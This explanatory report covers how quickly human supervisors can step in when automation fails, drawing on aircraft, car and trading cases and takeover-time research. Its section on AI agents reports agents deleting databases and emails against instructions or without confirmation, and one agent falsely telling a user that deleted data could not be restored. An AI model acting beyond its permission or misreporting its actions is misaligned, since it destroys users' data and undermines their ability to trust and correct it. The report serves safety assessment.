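# Human takeover timing and alarm fatigue in supervising automated agents

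## What it means to rely on a person to step in

Designers of aircraft, cars, chemical plants and AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) often count on a person to step in when the automation goes wrong. That person is the supervisor, and an intervention is anything the supervisor does to stop, correct, refuse or take over what the system is doing. A safety assessment that counts on interventions depends on the prediction, which can be wrong, that the supervisor will notice the trouble, understand it and do the right thing in time.

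### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a prediction of this kind about the pilots of its 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger it repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

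The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both inquiries. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and so calls for less protection in the design. In giving this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the changed flight path or the heavier control column, and would immediately trim against it. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a failure pilots know well, and follow its procedure, which includes cutting off the electric trim with two switches.

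*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how quickly Boeing expected pilots to step in. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance presumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds, and Boeing applied the same figure to MCAS. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten to use the cutoff switch and found the condition "catastrophic", because by then the crew could no longer arrest the aircraft's excess speed. A Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether they should design for the quick response or assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between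 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had passed it to the FAA.

The test involved only two pilots flying a tightening turn, a harsher manoeuvre than the normal flight to which the "major" rating applied, so it does not show how long an airline crew would need after take-off. But it does show that a professional test pilot, in a session arranged to study this failure, could take more than twice the assumed time. There was also little evidence to support the assumed time. The committee quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, which looked for studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilot recognition and reaction times and found none.

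Boeing's simulator tests also omitted the faulty sensor, reproducing only the stabiliser movement it could cause. On the real flights, according to the NTSB, the sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with those on the other side, which produced further alerts. All of this began around lift-off, before MCAS had moved the stabiliser.

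Three crews met this situation, and each responded differently:

- The crew of Lion Air 610 countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, using the trim switches each time. They did not fully counter the last few.
- A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. After several activations they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. They landed safely.
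- On the Ethiopian flight the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, some twelve seconds after it began. After a second activation the crew discussed the cutoff switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to go on pulling. About 32 seconds before impact the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

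All of these crews felt the nose drop and responded. The difference between the flight that landed and Lion Air 610 was that the crew that landed worked out what kind of failure they had. Delay also made recovery harder. Boeing had assumed that the control column alone could restore level flight. But Indonesian investigators, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations without any counter-trim.

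The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response. More broadly, it criticized FAA guidance that let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly, without clearly explaining how to account for multiple alerts. The safety assessments of other aircraft might therefore contain the same flaw. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop ways to validate assumptions about pilots and to set standards for displays that make clear which failure matters most. NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) noted in his Senate testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, that Indonesia's final accident report repeated all seven of the NTSB's recommendations.

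The NTSB accepted that training and previous experience affect how people respond, so better-trained crews might have coped. But if the design is safe only with better pilots than the ones who will fly it, assessing it as safe is a mistake, whoever is to blame for the pilots' training.

### Four ways of stepping in

"A person will step in" can describe quite different jobs, depending on what starts the intervention and what happens if the person does nothing.

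| Way of stepping in | What starts it | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a takeover request | The automation asks the person to resume control | A self-driving car reaches roadworks that it cannot handle | The fallback begins, if the system has one |
| Answering an alarm | A signal reports a possible problem | A patient monitor reports a low heart rate | The problem, if real, continues |
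| Answering an approval prompt | The system asks before it acts | A coding agent asks to delete a folder | The action waits |
| Interrupting unasked | Only what the person notices | A user sees an agent editing the wrong database | The system carries on |

A fallback is what the system does by itself if nobody responds, such as slowing to a stop or pausing. The last column matters a good deal for safety. With an approval prompt, an absent supervisor delays the work but lets nothing through, and the danger is a supervisor who approves without looking. When the supervisor has to interrupt without being asked, either absence or inattention lets the harm happen.

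Real situations mix these jobs. The 737 MAX crews had many alarms about airspeed, altitude and a possible stall. To stop MCAS, they had to recognise, largely unprompted, that the trim system was at fault, while the alarms drew their attention elsewhere. The number of alerts in a cockpit or control room is therefore a poor guide to whether any of them leads to the intervention that the safety case needs.

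All four jobs require the same chain of steps. The supervisor has to notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. US aviation law has much of this chain built into it: under a rule that the NTSB quotes, alerts must be easy to detect and understand, and must let the crew identify the problem and determine the right action, even when several alerts come at once. The steps also have to fit into the time budget, which runs from the first signal or visible sign of trouble to the last moment at which an intervention still prevents the harm:

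time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

The inequality has to hold for slow responders as well as typical ones. In Boeing's simulator, the pilot who responded in four seconds recovered, but the one who took more than ten did not. Averaging their response times would have hidden the slower pilot's failure.

The whole chain is also less reliable than any single step. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten when the steps before it have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The numbers are only illustrative, but this is why improving one step is not enough. A loud takeover request makes the supervisor very likely to notice a problem but does almost nothing to help them understand it. An approval prompt goes further because it presents the supervisor with a decision, but they may still not understand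 what the proposed action would do. A supervisor who interrupts without being prompted gets no help with any of the steps.

### The same assumption in rules for cars and AI

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary for cars. This engineering standard sorts driving automation into levels by what the person still has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes without being prompted. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all of the driving under limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, the car also does all of the driving under limited conditions, but it gets itself to safety when something fails, so nobody needs to step in.

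The assumption about the person is easiest to miss at Level 3. SAE distinguishes monitoring from being "receptive", and compares the Level 3 driver to someone who notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having been watching it. The driver must also respond to an evident fault in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, even if the car issues no request. SAE describes its levels as descriptive, not normative. A Level 3 label records the role that the design gives the driver, but it is not evidence that drivers can fill that role. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly they actually take over.

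AI policy relies on people in much the same way. The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk", including remote biometric identification and some AI components of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses.

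The article sets no response time and no minimum share of failures that overseers must catch. Unlike the US rule on cockpit alerts, it doesn't expressly require the system to signal that something is wrong, so it relies heavily on overseers to step in unprompted. It requires only that they can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may help, but it doesn't always prevent the bias.

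The drafters could not have chosen a single number of seconds to suit both a border checkpoint and a medical device, and a strict reading of "effectively" might require evidence that the oversight works. Technical standards would be the natural place for such detail, but they are late, which is partly why the EU postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from their general start date of 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but does not yet bind anyone, so providers have a year or more to find out whether their overseers can do what it assumes.

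### The questions an assessor must answer

The question about the time budget comes first because the later ones are worth asking only if a person could plausibly respond within it. If no one could, neither training nor better alarm design will make the arrangement work, and the system needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a person.

1. How long is the time budget, and does it shrink while the supervisor is still working out what is wrong?
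2. When the system asks for help, how long do supervisors take to respond, including the slow ones, and how well do they then perform?
3. If the system fails without any signal, will the supervisor notice at all?
4. How many of the signals are false, and how have supervisors come to treat the true ones as a result?
5. How many alarms, or how many automated systems, must one person handle at the same time?
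6. If the system keeps asking for approval, does the supervisor still examine what they are approving?
7. How often will the supervisor step in when it would have been better to leave the system alone, and what harm does that do?
8. Taking all of this together, what share of dangerous failures will the supervisor stop in time, and what test would show that the estimate is wrong?

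## How much time there is to step in

A supervisor's time budget runs from the first moment they could know that something is wrong to the last moment an intervention would still prevent the harm. An assessor can work out these two moments separately. To find the later one, the assessor defines the harm, such as a collision with a barrier or the loss of a customer database, precisely enough to say when it happens, and then works backwards.

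A person usually has to step in some time before the harm would occur, because interventions take time to work. A car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres a second. Under hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²), it needs about four seconds and 65 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle becomes visible 200 metres ahead, the car will hit it in about six seconds without braking. To stop in time, the driver must notice the obstacle, understand the situation, decide what to do and get a foot on the brake within the first 135 metres, or about four seconds.

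The start of the time budget is harder to determine than its end, because when a supervisor could know of a problem depends on how people work. A warning sent to a mailbox nobody reads does not alert the supervisor. The budget is therefore worth calculating twice, once from the first sign that existed and once from the first sign the supervisor would in practice have looked at. Better monitoring could recover the difference without anyone having to react faster.

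Some harms build up over time, so there is no single last moment to step in. The time available depends on how much loss the organisation can tolerate. If it can tolerate a loss of *L* and losses grow by *r* per minute, someone has to stop the system within *L*/*r* minutes.

Supervisors have more time to step in when an action can be reversed. If a deleted file stays recoverable for 30 days, the supervisor has until the end of that period to restore it, and can learn of the mistake from its consequences. A fallback prevents the harm when the supervisor misses the deadline. Neither helps if the original failure can disable it, as when the command that deletes a database also deletes its backups.

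### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) builds a time budget into the approval of cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all of the driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation's name for a takeover request is a "transition demand", and it prescribes what follows one:

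- At the start, the car suspends whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. It goes on driving and may slow down.
- After four seconds at the latest, the warning must escalate.
- After ten seconds at the earliest, if the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take control while this is happening.

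For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit where the journey plan ends, the car must issue the demand early enough to finish the whole sequence before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds of driving, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. Unless it slows down earlier, the car must therefore issue the demand at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, the limit in the regulation's original version, 14 seconds and 200 metres are enough.

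The driver gets less protection from unexpected events. When the car meets roadworks, bad weather or a load fallen from a truck, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, so how early the demand comes depends on the car's sensors. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake hard or swerve. After a severe failure it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, and according to the regulation it may then no longer meet all the requirements. So the ten seconds are the minimum wait before the fallback in ordinary cases. They do not guarantee that the road ahead will stay clear for that long, or measure how long drivers need.

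The regulation also limits how long the car may keep driving without a driver who can respond. The car must look for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two of them in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing a transition demand. With the ten seconds that follow, a driver who loses consciousness could go almost a minute before the car starts to stop, which is tolerable only because the car is still driving competently in the meantime.

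The fallback has its own risks. The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, but if it cannot change lanes by itself, it stops in its current lane on the motorway.

### Which Level 3 cars are on sale

As of December 2026, no new Level 3 car appears to be on ordinary sale in Europe, the United States or China. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had offered the best-known systems. InsideEVs reported that the facelifted Mercedes S-Class would come without Drive Pilot, the only Level 3 system certified in the United States. According to S&P Global (2026), Mercedes was also expected to drop Drive Pilot from the electric EQS, and BMW was discontinuing its equivalent with the facelift of the 7 Series. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

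The manufacturers cite cost and weak demand, but the limits that keep the time budget manageable probably contributed. Drive Pilot worked only up to 95 km/h in Germany. According to WardsAuto, it was limited to 40 mph in the United States and worked only in California and Nevada. At 40 mph a car covers 180 metres in ten seconds, half as far as at 130 km/h, so its sensors need less range. But a driver who has paid thousands of euros for the system can use it mainly in traffic jams.

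China is still testing Level 3 cars. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models, the Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S, which Just Auto says can drive themselves at up to 50 km/h in urban congestion and 80 km/h on expressways. Private buyers cannot use the system yet. Caixin Global (2025) reported that only certified drivers may operate the 46 Deepal cars. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reported that the Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km on designated routes by mid-October 2026. Volkswagen also has a Chinese permit, but it covers testing and not sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ.

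Regulation 157 governs approval in Europe and other places that apply it, while manufacturers in the United States face a state-by-state process. China's first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

Most drivers who supervise automation have a Level 2 system. They must watch the road throughout, and no rule guarantees them ten seconds to take over. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h under a Level 2 system on an expressway in Anhui province, where roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. The car hit a concrete barrier, and three people died.

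Xiaomi published a timeline three days later. At 22:44:24 the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. At 22:44:25 the driver took over, turning the wheel and pressing the brake pedal about a third of the way. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the crash was about 97 km/h.

So the warning came roughly two to four seconds before the impact, when the car was perhaps 60 to 120 metres from the barrier. The car needed about 65 metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver had between zero and two seconds to start braking hard enough to avoid the crash. The driver took about one second to respond. Harder braking would have made the impact slower and might have prevented it if the warning came closer to four seconds ahead, but the design left almost no time for an ordinary human response.

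A driver who was watching the road would have had more time, counted from the first visible sign of the roadworks. Xiaomi's timeline includes a warning for taking hands off the wheel, about seven and a half minutes before the crash. Xiaomi produced this timeline itself and had an interest in showing that its car had warned the driver. Even by that account, a driver who relied on the obstacle warning had very little chance of avoiding the crash.

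Chinese regulators first restricted marketing. In April 2025, the industry ministry and other departments banned terms such as "autonomous driving" for Level 2 cars, as China Services Info reported. A mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 for new models seeking approval. According to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), its main provisions require cars to monitor the driver, lock the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated violations and record driving data, while the driver always remains responsible. The approval draft required cars to continuously detect whether the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes off the road.

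Driver monitoring of this kind gives the driver more time to step in by making it more likely that they see the roadworks before the car detects them. It doesn't help when the car detects a barrier too late. The approval draft also had rules on how the car itself should reduce the risk and choose a place to stop, which matter more in that case. New models are a small part of the problem, since about 61 million passenger cars in China already had Level 2 functions by August 2026.

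### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had far more time to step in than the Xiaomi driver, but still lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is a settled order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its share orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function, unused for years, and the new orders switched it on. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. After a change in 2005 that Knight never retested, the function no longer received the count, so it kept sending orders after an order was complete. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45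 minutes.

The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that named the order router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The emails gave the firm 89 minutes to prevent the entire loss, but senior staff saw the problem only once the market opened and large positions built up in an account that held unmatched trades.

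That account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If the positions grew at their average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. No person could have enforced the limit, but an automatic stop could have. Knight already had one for some strategies in another trading group.

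A person could still have prevented most of the loss. Spread evenly, $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes might have saved about $400 million. (The true figure depends on prices and on when Knight sold its positions.) But Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect. Its technologists looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. They would have done better to stop the system first, since they did not need to know the cause to do that.

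### AI agents that delete things

An AI agent with access to a database or mailbox can do serious damage with one command, and may issue many commands between human inputs. The affected users in three incidents have publicly described what happened, but only one gave a duration.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out afterwards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried the platform's rollback function and it worked. Although he had no time to stop the deletion, he had plenty of time to undo it, as long as he did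 not rely on what the agent told him.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her confirmation. It started deleting them without waiting. She quickly noticed and understood the problem, but she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, the mailbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Most of the delay came from reaching a control that worked, so a stop button on her phone would have saved more emails than closer attention.

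The shortest of the three incidents happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, with a single call to the hosting provider, Railway. The call also deleted the backups stored with the database. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay to that kind of deletion. Nobody watching the agent could reliably have caught a single command, but the delay lets someone who learns of a deletion an hour later still reverse it.

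The table lists these cases by the time available and separates those where a quicker intervention would have helped from those that needed a different safeguard.

| Case | Time available | Would a faster person have helped? | What else could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | None before the deletion | No | Prior approval; undo, which worked |
| Xiaomi SU7, from the warning | About 0–2 seconds to begin hard braking | Barely | Earlier detection; a driver already watching the road |
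| PocketOS database | Nine seconds, for one command | No | Prior approval; delayed deletion |
| Level 3 car at 130 km/h, planned event | At least 19 seconds | Not needed if the fallback works | The car stops by itself |
| OpenClaw mailbox | Long enough to run to a computer | Yes | A stop control within reach; enforced approval |
| Knight Capital, after the opening | 45 minutes, at about $10 million a minute | Yes, for most of the loss | An automatic trading limit |
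| Knight Capital, from the first email | 89 minutes before any loss | Yes | A second check of the installation |

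## How fast and how well drivers take over when asked

A driver who gets a takeover request may have been watching a film for half an hour. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, and it has to be shorter than the time budget. The speed and quality of a takeover need separate evidence, because a driver can respond in two seconds but swerve into an occupied lane.

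### From the signal to stable control

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, timed the steps of a takeover in a BMW driving simulator. A tone sounded and an icon lit up while drivers were busy with a task on a screen. On average, drivers looked away from the task after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after about one and a half seconds. Those given five seconds before a collision made their first deliberate input after 2.1 seconds, and those given seven made it after 2.9. Drivers first glanced at the side mirror at about three seconds, so they had typically begun to act by the time they checked for traffic behind them.

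An input counted as deliberate if it turned the wheel by at least two degrees or pressed the brake pedal to at least 10% of its travel. Smaller movements mostly steady the car. Many later studies adopted these thresholds, but according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2026) review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button to switch the automation off. Drivers take about the same time to return their hands to the wheel in every situation, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The deliberate input follows a decision, and its timing varies far more. Published takeover times are therefore comparable only if they were measured to the same event.

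Steady steering comes much later than either event, after tens of seconds.

### A typical simulator experiment

The BMW experiment illustrates the conditions under which a published takeover time can be measured. Its 32 drivers were BMW employees with an average age of 28. They first practised driving the simulator, switching the automation on and off, and recognising the request. Then the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they worked on a visually demanding task, with a running score to keep them absorbed. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request.

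After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the driver's own lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. Half the drivers had five seconds before hitting the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. For comparison, a separate group drove the same road manually, without any warning. Each person encountered the crash only once, so nobody could improve with practice.

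Takeover researchers usually call the interval between the request and the collision the "time budget". *Lead time* is a clearer name, because the driver must act before the interval ends. At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 metres in seven seconds and needs about 69 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who means to stop must therefore start braking within 4.9 seconds if the lead time is seven seconds, or within 2.9 seconds if it is five.

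Experiments still follow this pattern. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a simulated car that drove at 100 km/h and requested a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. Participants were doing a memory task, and the request came at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. Each person went through combinations of three traffic densities and three tasks. Repeating the event yields more data per participant than the BMW design did, but participants know what to expect after the first few requests.

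### Averages from 129 studies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, such as "holding a phone, in light traffic". These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of the differences by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study, where little else differed. The table gives the average difference in seconds.

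| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time available, compared with short | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Holding a device, compared with hands free | +1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | More than five |
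| Request the driver could anticipate, compared with one they could not | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Some request, compared with none | −0.58 s | More than five |
| Second takeover, compared with first | −1.00 s | More than five |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. UN Regulation 157 requires the car's built-in screens to be suspended, but this doesn't affect handheld phones. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

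They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. The baseline is a predicted average of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who has free hands and a visual task, and who hears the request on an empty road with at most eight seconds before a collision. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and traffic that the driver must take into account multiplies it by 1.20, which gives about 3.3 seconds. If there is also no urgency, the predicted average rises to about 5.2 seconds.

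Age had no consistent effect, although older people generally react more slowly in simple tests. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by becoming less absorbed in other activities. The researchers call for studies of drivers over 80, about whom the experiments provide little evidence.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Every figure above is harder to interpret because takeover time depends on how much time drivers have. Drivers who have longer use it to check the mirrors, adjust the seat and look at the road before touching the controls. A measured takeover time therefore reflects both a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so, a distinction Zhang and colleagues borrow from research on braking.

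Average takeover times in their collection ranged from 0.87 seconds, when participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the car counted down from 60 seconds. The second group could surely have acted sooner, but had no reason to. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites an earlier review in which drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what else they were doing. When Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in non-critical conditions at the University of Southampton, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, as The Engineer reported in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*.

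Treating 25.7 seconds as the time a driver needs would rule out systems that most people could handle. An average response time of about two seconds, measured with a collision five seconds away, does not prove that five seconds is enough, because those drivers had to hurry and may have acted before they understood the situation.

Short lead times also distort average takeover times. Researchers cannot record a takeover time of six seconds if the car hits the obstacle after five. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reported means also left out participants who never reacted, so they describe only the people who took over. To find out whether drivers can meet a given deadline, researchers have to impose that deadline and count everyone who misses it.

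### How slow the slowest drivers are

Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures the spread between the 520 averages, not between individual drivers. Each average smooths out the differences between the people in its condition, so readers cannot use the standard deviation to estimate how long the slowest driver in a hundred will take.

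A worked example gives an idea of the answer. Suppose that individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. This has a long tail of slow responses, as measured takeover times usually do. For a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, its two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

With a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, σ = 0.4724 and μ = 0.9870. The 95th and 99th percentiles are then

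e^(0.9870 + 1.645 × 0.4724) ≈ 5.8 seconds

e^(0.9870 + 2.326 × 0.4724) ≈ 8.1 seconds

One driver in twenty takes almost twice the average time or longer, and one in a hundred takes more than two and a half times the average. At 120 km/h with seven seconds' warning, a driver must start braking within 4.9 seconds to stop before the obstacle. If the average takeover time is three seconds, about one in ten drivers would start too late. Some of them could still steer around the obstacle, and seeing it might make them hurry.

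The example reasonably assumes a standard deviation of half the mean. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median, close to the ratio of 1.118 given by the example's log-normal distribution. The ratio of standard deviation to mean varies between experiments. It was only about a fifth for braking times in the BMW simulator, but close to half in several conditions tabulated by Liang and colleagues.

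The table shows how much the result depends on such choices.

| Assumed distribution | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Share slower than ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 3 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 6.5 s | 1 in 650,000 |
| Log-normal, mean 3 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | 5.8 s | 8.1 s | 1 in 370 |
| Log-normal, mean 3 s, standard deviation 2 s | 6.8 s | 10.2 s | 1 in 90 |
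| Log-normal, mean 4 s, standard deviation 2 s | 7.8 s | 10.7 s | 1 in 68 |

The first two rows have the same mean and standard deviation and similar 95th percentiles, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand in how many drivers need over ten seconds. A typical experiment cannot show which is right. Many of the 129 studies had about 20 participants, and a random group of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of the slowest 1% of drivers. Even the log-normal tail does not account for drivers who have fainted or fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data because crashes depend on such extreme cases.

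### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

A driver who has looked away for ten minutes doesn't know which cars are nearby or how fast they are going. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Lu, Coster and de Winter studied how quickly it returns in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of the view from the driver's seat on a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars nearby. After each video, the viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

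Longer viewing helped people judge the number of cars more accurately up to about 7 seconds, and the cars' positions up to about 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. This order is plausible, since people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. Drivers need to know relative speed to decide whether the gap in the next lane is closing.

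These times are not a minimum for a safe takeover. The viewers had to remember every car, including some that a driver could ignore, and they had no car to control. All were between 20 and 31 years old. But they were watching attentively from the start, whereas a real driver must first put something down and look up.

Viewers who felt they had too little time did not reliably perform worse than the others. A driver's report of feeling ready to take over is therefore weak evidence that the driver knew what was around them.

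Lu and colleagues also summarise simulator studies of how lead time affects drivers' performance. In one, only a few drivers got safely through a hazard with a lead time of two seconds, while five or eight seconds made driving considerably safer. In another, people needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving themselves.

### Braking, steering and settling down

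In the BMW experiment, Gold and colleagues found that a longer lead time improved some aspects of the response. Drivers with seven seconds steered more and braked less than those with five. They used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds to reach a decision, which left them about 1.2 seconds more to carry out the manoeuvre. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

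Even with seven seconds' notice, the drivers who took over drove much more harshly than those who had been driving manually throughout. Their peak acceleration after the request, combining braking and swerving, averaged 5.7 m/s², compared with 1.8 m/s² for the manual drivers. With five seconds' notice, the averages were 6.8 and 2.9 m/s². The difference between takeover and manual driving was statistically significant at both lead times, but the difference between the two takeover groups was not. The groups were small, with 5 to 15 people each after exclusions.

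The experiment does not show how lead time affects the number of collisions. The middle lane was always empty, so drivers who changed lanes without looking did not hit another vehicle. Only a minority checked their blind spot over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues concluded that the risk of a collision would have been high if another vehicle had been there.

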